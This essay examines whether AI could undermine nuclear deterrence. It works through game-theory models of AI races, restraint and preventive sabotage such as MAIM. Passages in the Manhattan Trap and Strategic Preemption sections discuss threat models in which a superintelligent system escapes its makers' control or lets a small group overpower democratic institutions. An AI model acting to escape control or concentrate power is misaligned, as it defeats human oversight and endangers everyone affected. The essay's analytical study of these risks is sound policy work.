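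Fearon adds that some things are unpredictable for any intelligence. If a commander privately tossed a coin to choose a route, no AI could know the route in advance. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. But he sees little sense in racing for such powers, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

### How reliable a first strike would have to be

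Suppose a country has 100 nuclear warheads and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. On average, five survive. If each attempt is independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent.

However, failures might not be independent. Warheads on the same submarine are lost or saved together, and one flaw in a command system could stop every missile from launching. The table shows how much this matters.

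| What the attacker must destroy | Chance of success for each | Warheads surviving on average | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate warheads | 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 100 separate warheads | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 100 separate warheads | 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 5 submarines with 20 warheads each | 95% | 5 | 77% |
| 100 warheads that all share one fate | 95% | 5 | 95% |

The average is the same in the first and last rows, but the attacker's chance of complete success rises from 0.6 percent to 95 percent. In the last row, a failed attack leaves all 100 warheads intact. The 0.6 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how safe a real arsenal is, especially one that depends on a few submarines.

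Fearon's point about testing holds up better. An attacker's errors can be linked too, since a decoy that fools one copy of a recognition program will probably fool the others. Testing sensors and missiles one at a time would not reveal a flaw that they all shared. The attacker could discover it only by launching the whole operation, which it could do only once. If an adviser told a president that the plan had a 95 percent chance of success, that figure would come from a model that had never been checked against a real attack.

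The chance of complete success strongly affects how large the prize would have to be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the value at which a first strike breaks even as

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance of success, D is the damage from retaliation and I is a fixed cost paid either way. If I is small enough to ignore, a 0.6 percent chance requires a prize worth about 168 times the damage. A 95 percent chance requires one worth only about a nineteenth of it.

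The formula weights every failure equally, and strategists disagree about whether it should. Most academic deterrence theorists think that even a few surviving weapons would do unacceptable damage, so destroying 90 percent of an arsenal would achieve little. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, based on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, AI could make threats against a nuclear power more believable even if a first strike never became perfect.

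Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that deterrence will probably survive, because an attacker must be nearly certain of success, while the defender only has to create doubt. They are less sure it would survive very fast AI progress. If a state turned better AI into military advantage faster than its rivals could adapt, the rivals' weapons could be vulnerable for a time.

### The case that a large lead would be enough

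Pimpale thinks deterrence has lasted mainly because disarming a rival costs too much, and that AI could change this. The key quantity is the cost-exchange ratio, or how much one side must spend to cancel each weapon the other side adds. In Pimpale's example, a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor to stop, which puts the defender at a disadvantage. By the mid-2030s, AI might cut the leader's costs tenfold while the rival's stayed the same.

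This would be difficult, judging by Pimpale's figures. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. At the two rocket companies Pimpale examined, research and administration took between about half and 70 percent of spending. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the cut would have to come from cheaper production. Some parts could be made more cheaply. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand, mainly because of design and testing. But a leader would also need factories that could produce tens of thousands of interceptors.

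The military plan is stronger than the economics. In the version Pimpale finds most feasible, the attack comes without warning in peacetime. Submarines near the coast launch missiles that arrive in under ten minutes, before leaders can assess the situation and respond, and missile defences intercept any surviving warheads fired in retaliation. In the 100-warhead example, defences that stopped 90 percent of the survivors would raise the chance that nothing got through from 0.6 percent to about 61 percent, again assuming independent failures. Missile defences could therefore be very useful after a first strike even if they would be hopeless against a full arsenal.

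A defender might respond too slowly. Pimpale estimates that an attacker with a sufficient lead in AI would take two to five years to build what it needed. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that work on the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. Decoys and tunnels are quicker to build, and a defender would notice tens of thousands of interceptors going into orbit. It might not notice better software for analysing data that the attacker already collected, so that kind of improvement would be harder to counter in time.

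*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a first strike alone would probably not work, but that nuclear weapons only give a state more time. The state leading in AI could make a series of demands, each too small to justify a nuclear war, while its economy and defences pulled further ahead. The extra time would help only a state that could develop its own AI. The essay therefore concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China. Russia, with almost no AI industry, might keep its warheads and still decline until its government collapsed, as the Soviet Union's did. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm.

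This makes the capabilities gap a more serious threat to North Korea, Fearon's main example, than to China. Chinese developers are months behind American ones, and Pimpale's plan would take years. Only an intelligence explosion would be likely to widen that gap fast enough. The Soviet example also partly supports Fearon, since nobody invaded Russia when the Soviet Union fell. But a government might fear collapse as much as invasion, and its nuclear weapons would not protect it from collapse.

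### The danger of believing it

A false belief that deterrence was failing could still start a war. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, stresses that governments act on what they expect a technology to do, even if they are wrong. A state that expected to lose its deterrent might attack first, or attack its rival's AI projects. It would more likely start by putting its weapons on higher alert. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that nuclear powers would then have to take ambiguous signs of an attack more seriously.

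Something similar happened in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of some nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer, although NATO was not planning to attack. The Soviets had a computer program, VRYAN, to assess the risk of an American first strike, and *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) attributes the scare partly to bias in that assessment.

Uncertainty could also make leaders more careful. The Modern War Institute observes that a government that can't tell whether its own systems have been fooled has good reason not to gamble on a first strike. But the same uncertainty encourages it to build more weapons and spy more aggressively. Warnings that deterrence is ending are older than today's AI. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, two leading scholars made one in 2006 and repeated it 17 years later.

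Reassuring a worried rival would be difficult. If American analysts could not find China's submarines, they would have no way to prove it, and Beijing would have little reason to believe them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani advise officials to be careful when talking about racing to build a wonder weapon, because Chinese planners will hear it.

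## Mathematical models of racing and restraint

A government deciding whether to race has to guess what its rival will do, and the rival has to guess in return. Game theory is the mathematics of such decisions. A game specifies the players, the choices open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number representing how much a player values an outcome overall, which here can include its effects on wealth, safety and survival.

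A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If everyone drives on the right, no driver gains by switching to the left, so everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium. Everyone driving on the left is another. Equilibria are stable, but they can be bad for every player.

The prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950, is the standard example of a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. Police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray, and both serve longer than if they had kept silent. If the AI race has this structure, each country does better by racing whether or not its rival races, though both would prefer joint restraint to a race between them.

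In a coordination game, each side does best by matching the other. The usual example is Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter should stay with the group if he trusts the others to stay, and go after a rabbit if he doesn't. If AI competition works this way, joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust, which is why some authors call this a trust dilemma. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that global AI competition is a stag hunt because countries can gain more by working together. In most formal models, the same game arises from a danger that both sides share.

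### How information about rivals affects risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the first formal account of how an AI race could erode caution. In its model, several teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

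A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Consider a race between two teams in which enmity (e) is 1 and the maximum capability (μ) is 2. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both take full precautions and there is no risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is one in three. If both capabilities are public, the risk rises to five in twelve, or about 42 percent.

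This happens because a team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, a strong team also cuts corners if its rival is close behind. In this example, a leader 0.3 ahead in capability would choose a safety level of 0.3 and accept a 70 percent chance of disaster. Close contests are more common than contests between two weak teams, so public information is more dangerous.

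Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and halving it cuts the risk from 42 to 23 percent when all teams' capabilities are public. More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60 percent.

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 beats state 2 with probability

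e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that leads by 0.5 wins 62 percent of the time if m is 1 and 95 percent of the time if m is 6. Decisiveness in this sense concerns who finishes first. It is different from a decisive strategic advantage, which concerns what the winner can do afterwards.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly improves a state's odds of winning. But public information is the more dangerous kind only in very decisive races, where m, the measure of decisiveness, is above about 6 in the main illustration. In other races it lowers the risk on balance, because some states learn that they are far apart and compete less, which outweighs the recklessness of those that learn they are close.

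Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical cases. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite within four months. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons secret and set off no race. Soviet leaders boasted of missiles they did not have, and the United States, believing it was behind, built its own so quickly that by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. These cases were chosen to fit the model, so they do not test it. The missile case also fits only loosely, since the United States responded by building more missiles, while the model is about skipping precautions.

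Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser as well as the winner can cause a disaster, for example in a failed test. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because its own care protects it less. AI development is probably closer to this kind of race than to one in which only the winner's system is dangerous, since every developer experiments with powerful models along the way.

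### When restraint is stable

The RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that simultaneously choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate, which means giving less attention to risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A. The other receives B, which is smaller but still positive because that country can adopt the technology later.

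If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger of accidents, misuse or war.

Suppose the rival is cautious. Caution is then worth 0.5A + 0.5B, and accelerating is worth (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain from accelerating:

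(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

If the rival accelerates, the country incurs c whatever it does, so c drops out and the gain from accelerating is (0.5 − x)(A − B). This is always positive, so the best reply to acceleration is to accelerate. The kind of game therefore depends on the best reply to a cautious rival. If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, that reply is also to accelerate, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, the best reply is caution, and they are in a coordination game.

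For example, if A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, the threshold is 0.2 × 60, or 12. The table shows one country's payoffs when c is below or above the threshold.

| This country's choice | Rival cautious, c = 5 | Rival accelerates, c = 5 | Rival cautious, c = 20 | Rival accelerates, c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70 | 53 | 70 | 38 |
| Accelerate | 77 | 65 | 62 | 50 |

When c is 5, each country does better by accelerating, whether the other accelerates or is cautious. Both therefore accelerate and get 65 each, although they would have gotten 70 each if both had been cautious. When c is 20, a country that expects the other to be cautious should be cautious too.

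The cost c is an average over possible outcomes, so a small chance of a very large loss can produce it. If a catastrophe were twenty times as bad as winning is good, the loss would be 2,000. Accelerating would then produce a c of 5 if it raised the chance of catastrophe by a quarter of a percentage point, and 20 if it raised it by a full point. The game would change at an increase of 0.6 of a point. No forecasting method can distinguish risks that small for a technology nobody has built.

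Crossing the threshold makes restraint possible, but not necessarily likely. With these numbers, a cautious country gains c − 12 if its rival is also cautious and loses 12 if it isn't. Caution is therefore worthwhile only if the country thinks the chance that its rival will be cautious is greater than 12/c. It must be more than 60 percent confident when c is 20, and more than 92 percent confident when c is 13, even though the game is already a coordination game at that value.

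Governments could also make restraint stable by changing the payoffs, even if the danger stayed the same. If the second country's payoff rose from 40 to 80, perhaps because the winner had promised to share the benefits, the threshold for c would fall from 12 to 4. Restraint could then be stable even if c were only 5.

Abraham and colleagues next let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. In each round there is a probability p that it doesn't arrive. Both countries begin with caution, and if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. Ignoring anything they earn along the way, restraint holds in the example if

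c > 12(1 − p)

If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, c only has to exceed 1.2. A cost of 5, which led to racing in the single game, is now enough for restraint, because a country that cheats will probably face retaliation before AGI arrives. If the chance is 50 percent, c has to exceed 6, so a cost of 5 is too low and restraint fails.

In practice, a round is the time one country takes to notice that the other has sped up and to respond. Fast detection therefore makes restraint easier. The same formula implies that restraint becomes harder as AGI gets closer, because a single undetected burst of speed is then more likely to win the race.

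Income earned before AGI arrives could strengthen or weaken restraint. If AGI is far off, joint restraint can last as long as it brings higher returns in the meantime than joint racing. But AI companies already earn a great deal from each new generation of models, and if racing brings in more money than restraint, a long wait makes racing more tempting.

### A model with four outcomes

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. It models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, where the frontrunner may be more capable. Each state either pauses, which is fully safe, or races at a safety level of 0.85, meaning a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins.

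A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, each state loses C, which can be greater than 1. The model also includes an uncertainty term, σ. When σ is small, a state with slightly more capability or speed is almost sure to win.

Suppose the two states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, so W is 1 and losing is worth 0. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that races alone multiplies its odds by e^(0.15/σ). If σ is 0.2, this raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 68 percent, and its payoff is

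0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This is no better than 0.5 once C reaches about 0.76, so from that point a joint pause is stable.

If the rival is racing, a state that pauses still wins about 32 percent of the time, and its payoff is roughly 0.32 − 0.10C. If the state races too, its payoff is 0.425 − 0.15C. Pausing alone is better when C is above about 2.16. The table gives the resulting ranges, using unrounded figures, for two values of σ.

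| σ | Only racing is stable | Joint racing and a joint pause are both stable | Only a joint pause is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | C below 0.76 | C from 0.76 to 2.16 | C above 2.16 |
| 0.1 | C below 1.59 | C from 1.59 to 8.86 | C above 8.86 |

Roussel and colleagues call these worlds Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. A smaller winner's advantage (W) also favours a pause. If W falls from 1 to 0.7 and σ is 0.2, a joint pause becomes stable when C is only about 0.23.

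In the fourth world, Subversion, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races. For example, when C is 1 and σ is 0.2, a joint pause is stable if the states are equal. It is no longer stable if one state has a lead large enough to win 73 percent of the time when both are equally careful. The frontrunner still prefers to pause whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and wants to win safely. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 27 to 44 percent by racing, which is worth the risk at this value of C.

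This complicates the argument that a country should build a large lead so that it can slow down later. The lead would make the leader more willing to slow down but the laggard less willing. Real laggards may be more cautious. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another formal model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. *The IAEA Solution* describes a deal in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard stays out of the dangerous technology. Such a deal could sometimes hold without outside enforcement.

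Losing is worth 0 in this example, so a C of 0.76 means that the drop in value from losing to catastrophe is about three-quarters of the drop from winning to losing. Most people would surely consider human extinction much worse than that and set C much higher. But a ruler who expected defeat to mean prison or death might see little difference between losing and catastrophe, and would set C near zero.

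Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their equations, however, the two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so one of them always builds it. σ therefore acts as luck in the race, like a low m in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. The finding that uncertainty favours restraint applies to uncertainty about who will win, and does not show that doubts about whether superintelligence is possible would make states more careful.

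For the same reason, the "pause" is closer to slow, careful development than to a halt. Even if both states pause, one of them still wins the prize. A real halt would be harder to sustain, because a state that broke it would have no competitor. Suppose each side valued the status quo at 0.5 and a lone racer was certain to finish. Racing would then be worth 0.85 − 0.15C, and restraint would be stable only if C were above about 2.3, compared with 0.76 for the pause. On these numbers, an agreement to develop superintelligence slowly would require much less fear of catastrophe to hold than an agreement not to develop it.

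### Whether one careful state helps

The two models differ on what happens when only one state holds back. In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries face the full danger as soon as either accelerates, so a country that holds back alone is no safer and only lowers its chance of being first. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the risk depends on how careful the winner was. A state that pauses alone might still win, and the world would then be safe.

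Which model is more realistic depends on how a catastrophe would happen. If the first superintelligence determines the outcome, the winner's caution matters most. If the danger comes from experiments during the race or from a war over it, one careful state can do less to prevent a catastrophe. A second racer adds to the danger in Roussel and colleagues' model but not in Abraham and colleagues', though the latter suggest that later work could change this. With equal rivals and a σ of 0.2, Roussel and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe at about 10 percent if one state races and 15 percent if both do.

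*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is much more pessimistic, concluding that a greater danger would not slow the race at all. It assumes that the race has already begun and that each side expects the other to deploy AGI if it doesn't do so itself. Because both sides suffer if the AI escapes control, whoever built it, a state expects the same harm whether it deploys first or second, so that harm doesn't affect its decision. The payoff table above shows the same effect, since accelerating against a rival that accelerates is better by 12 points whether c is 5 or 20.

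The cancellation produces what the paper calls a "suicide region", in which states deploy even though they expect to be worse off. As the possible catastrophe gets worse, deployment is worthwhile in fewer situations, but states deploy just as early, so the region grows. A smaller disaster would not stop the race either, because the winner would still take nearly everything. The paper proposes two ways to change what each side stands to gain: making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm, and sharing the prize with the loser.

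The argument holds only if the danger is the same whoever deploys and the rival will continue regardless. If one state would be much more careful, letting it deploy first would lower the risk, and the harm would no longer cancel out. If each state might stop if the other did, they are still in the left-hand column for each value of c, where the size of the danger matters. A mutual agreement would require both governments to believe they were still in that column.

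The most recent model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), has two rival companies that can respond to each other at every moment. Each can develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. As long as the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good.

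Suppose profits grow by 10 percent a year when both companies race, and safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development. If both companies slow development to the pace of safety research, their profits grow by 5 percent a year instead. Both prefer this to racing once the risk of disaster from racing is equivalent to more than about 5 percent a year. Restraint may still be unstable, because a company that breaks away also takes profits from its rival.

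Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, racing and pacing are both possible at intermediate levels, and pacing is the only equilibrium when the risk is high. Roussel and colleagues used a very different model and found the same sequence for equal rivals, which is some reason to trust it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research helps, but racing remains a possible equilibrium even when safety research almost keeps up with development. The players are companies that count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China, though a state that fell behind could lose more than money.

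Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. If a company can hide its internal progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. Armstrong and colleagues found that public information could raise the risk, but teams in their model choose a safety level once, so they can use information about a rival only to judge how close the contest is. Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to a rival's move, but they have to see it first. Openness therefore helps most while countries can still adjust their speed, and it becomes most dangerous in a final sprint.

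### The dispute over which game it is

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts, for the sake of argument, two premises of the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and the second is that governments understand this and put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, a state must overcome three dangers to win the race.

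The first danger is that a rival facing permanent defeat might attack before the project was finished. The second is that the state could lose control of its own system, because a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its maker. The paper adds that only very rapid progress could produce such an advantage, and rapid progress leaves the least time to work out how to control the system. The third is that, even if the system stayed under control, the few people controlling it could overpower their own country's courts, legislature and army, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

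They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table swaps the last two values, which would make restraint best in every case.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is greater than one in nine. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, infers that the two countries could accept imperfect ways of checking on each other.

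The trust required for joint restraint depends partly on the value of racing alone, so Katzke and Futerman are not quite right that it falls as joint restraint becomes more valuable compared with joint racing. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the difference between joint restraint and joint racing would still be nine points, but the confidence required would rise from 11 to 50 percent. A state therefore has to consider how bad it would be to build superintelligence with no competitor, as well as how bad a joint race would be. Without a competitor, only the dangers of losing control and of concentrated power clearly apply.

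Another example in the same paper shows how much the result depends on the invented numbers. The United States thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling the superintelligence it is about to build. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China building one below 10 percent. That would require 90 percent confidence in Chinese restraint, compared with 11 percent in the payoff table. Including the risks of war and of a seizure of power at home would lower the confidence required. If building had a 40 percent chance of ending badly in any of these ways, 60 percent confidence would be enough.

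*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, reaches a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions. It responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent for AGI. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but if AGI is as dangerous as its critics believe, building it would be like firing the weapons. A country that stopped could not retaliate against one that secretly continued. Ash therefore thought an agreement could work only if the chance of catastrophe were well above 50 percent.

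In the post's model, nothing changes if neither side builds superintelligence. A side that builds it alone gains W if the system stays under control, and a catastrophe costs D. If p is the chance of catastrophe, building alone is worth

(1 − p)W − pD

This is negative, and the game is a stag hunt, whenever p is greater than W/(W + D). Ash's threshold of 50 percent is correct only if a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10 percent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

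The post shows that an agreement could be an equilibrium, but leaves open how much trust it would need. In the same model, when winning is as good as losing is bad, a state should hold back only if its confidence that the other will too is above (1 − p)W/(pD), where p is the probability of catastrophe, W is the value of winning and D is the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The state then has to be 90 percent confident if the probability of catastrophe is 11 percent, just past the threshold for an equilibrium, and 44 percent confident if it is 20 percent.

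The post correctly notes that the kind of game does not depend on how bad it is to lose, but the trust required for restraint does. If a government considered losing as bad as a catastrophe, the trust required would rise from 44 percent to 80 percent. Ash's fear of being helpless against a cheater is therefore a good reason to think restraint would be fragile, though it gives little reason to think the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

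*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) makes the underlying point without algebra. It argues that going fast is not clearly in the racer's own interest, so the fact that companies and countries are racing does not show that they should be.

Some models give more support to the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models a rivalry in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium when the game is played only once. Adding powerful new weapons, preemptive strikes or repeated play to the model makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to others.

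Repetition makes outcomes worse in Root's model but can improve them in the model by Abraham and colleagues. The threat of punishment deters cheating only if the victim can still retaliate. If one successful act of sabotage or one new weapon could end the contest, there might be no later round in which to retaliate.

### The payoffs

The disagreement over which game describes the race is about three quantities that nobody has measured: the value of being first, how much speed improves the odds, and how much danger it adds. The algebra can show which combinations make restraint stable, but not which combination is real. Even the 15 percent risk in the model by Roussel and colleagues comes from surveys of expert opinion. Lowering it to 5 percent, while keeping equal rivals, a winner who takes everything and a σ of 0.2, would raise the C needed for a joint pause from 0.76 to about 1.21.

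In any case, governments would act on what they believed the payoffs to be. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay explaining the work of Roussel and colleagues to general readers, argues that fear of losing control has grown since 2023, but that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect racing to be worth the risk.

The two governments might also disagree about c. If, in the example from Abraham and colleagues, Washington believes c is 20 and Beijing believes it is 5, Beijing accelerates whatever Washington does. Washington would prefer joint restraint, but it accelerates too if it knows what Beijing believes. The less worried government decides the outcome, so new evidence of danger would lead to restraint only if it convinced both governments and each knew the other was convinced.

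A country's leaders may also have different payoffs from the country as a whole. Roussel and colleagues point out that American parties compete for the presidency every four years, which favours policies with quick results. A president might gain from a breakthrough before the next election and leave most of the danger to a successor, even if restraint would be better for the country.

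## Whether a rival would attack or sabotage an AI project

In most of the models above, a state that falls behind can only speed up or accept defeat. A real government could also try to stop its rival's project with a preventive attack, meaning one made now to keep the rival from becoming stronger later. The attack could be hacking or sabotage as well as open war.

### Why an expected shift in power can cause war

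War kills people and destroys wealth, so two governments can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why they may fail to agree when power is shifting. The rising state can offer generous terms today, but it can't bind itself to keep them once it is stronger. The declining state knows this and may choose to fight while its chances are still good. Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that great powers have typically started major wars when they were still strong but expected a steep decline.

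Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 1 a year for ten years, and a war would give the winner all of it. The declining state has a 0.5 chance of winning a war now, but after the first year its chance falls to 0.1 because its rival will have finished a powerful AI system. If its share of the prize in each later year equals that chance, it gets 0.1 a year for nine years, or 0.9 in all. Even if the rising state gives up the whole prize in the first year, peace is worth only 1.9 to the declining state. War now is worth 5, half of the total prize, minus the losses from fighting. The declining state is therefore better off attacking unless it would lose more than 3.1 in the fighting.

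Both states would do better to split the prize evenly for all ten years, which would give each of them 5 without a war. But after the first year the rising state could win a war nine times out of ten, and nothing would stop it from demanding nine-tenths of the prize. Both states can foresee that demand, so the declining state does better to fight early than to wait, even though neither has misjudged the other.

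The result depends on how certain, how sudden and how lasting the shift is.

| What the declining state expects | Most it can get from peace | Peace is better if war costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Its chance falls to 0.1 after one year | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Even odds of that fall, and otherwise no change | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| Its chance falls in equal steps, reaching 0.1 in year ten | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Its chance falls to 0.1 after one year, and the prize lasts fifty years | 5.9 | 19.1 |

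Nuclear retaliation would greatly increase the attacker's losses from war. If the attacker would lose 100 in a nuclear exchange, or ten times the original prize, a 3.1 percent chance of one would cancel the gain from attacking in the first case. But a decisive strategic advantage is lasting by definition, so a government that expected its rival to gain one would be closer to the last case, in which an attacker would accept up to a 19 percent chance of the same exchange.

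Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that AI will lead to such a war. Officials who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing. Yet the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

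Whether a state attacks therefore depends heavily on what its leaders believe about AI, as Burdette and Demelash also find in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House collection, adds that the leading state might attack too, to protect an advantage it had just won. But China might not want to stop an American project. If its leaders expected to copy American AI and put it to better use, an attack would destroy the research that Chinese spies hoped to collect.

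### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The idea of using force to limit AI is older than MAIM. In a 2023 *TIME* article, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of force exists even without an agreement. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, and they think this prospect gives every state with a large AI project a reason not to try.

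The threatened actions form an escalation ladder that runs from covert disruption through open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A state that starts with a small action can see whether it is enough, and its rival has a chance to back down before a larger one.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading powers are already in this situation, because rivals have both the motive and the means to sabotage a project. A rival has reason to fear domination if the project succeeds and a shared disaster if its developers lose control. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes several weaknesses that a rival could exploit. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chains for the best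 chips are fragile. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but the work would slow it down in the race.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in that a state acts before its rival's project is finished, rather than threatening to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They expect the arrangement to be temporary, and want it to hold for some years, until states can build something they can verify.

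Governments would make deterrence more stable by telling each other which AI projects they would consider intolerable, building data centres far from cities, and not fortifying the centres in ways that looked like preparation for a breakout. They would also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney find it unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. The distinction matters because each would be supported by different evidence. Spies and hackers might well interfere with AI projects without making the world any safer. Governments might also not choose to keep all large projects open to sabotage, even if doing so would make the world safer.

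### Unclear thresholds and hidden progress

A state can deter an act only if its rival knows roughly which act will bring a response. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI improves gradually. A developer could move towards superintelligence in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack, a method strategists call salami slicing.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a threshold at an "intelligence recursion", when AI carries out AI research and development with no human involvement rather than only assisting. The leading companies have given AI a growing share of their research, and an outsider would struggle to tell when human contributions stopped mattering.

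This threshold may also come too late. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal might soon follow automated research. An earlier threshold would be hard to define, because a model trained to program well will probably also be good at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often find ways to make it more capable after training.

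Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact thresholds. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested this by taking down the American power grid. This is a fair point about events that everyone would notice, but vague threats work less well against gradual change inside a company's data centre, because neither side may know that anyone has crossed a threshold.

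Even clear thresholds would be of little use if a rival could cross them in secret. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior American officials still refused to believe the evidence. The Modern War Institute expects no similar way to detect superintelligence, and thinks that governments may recognise it only gradually after it exists. Satellites can easily spot large data centres, but their images don't show whether a data centre is being used to run a chatbot or to design the next generation of AI.

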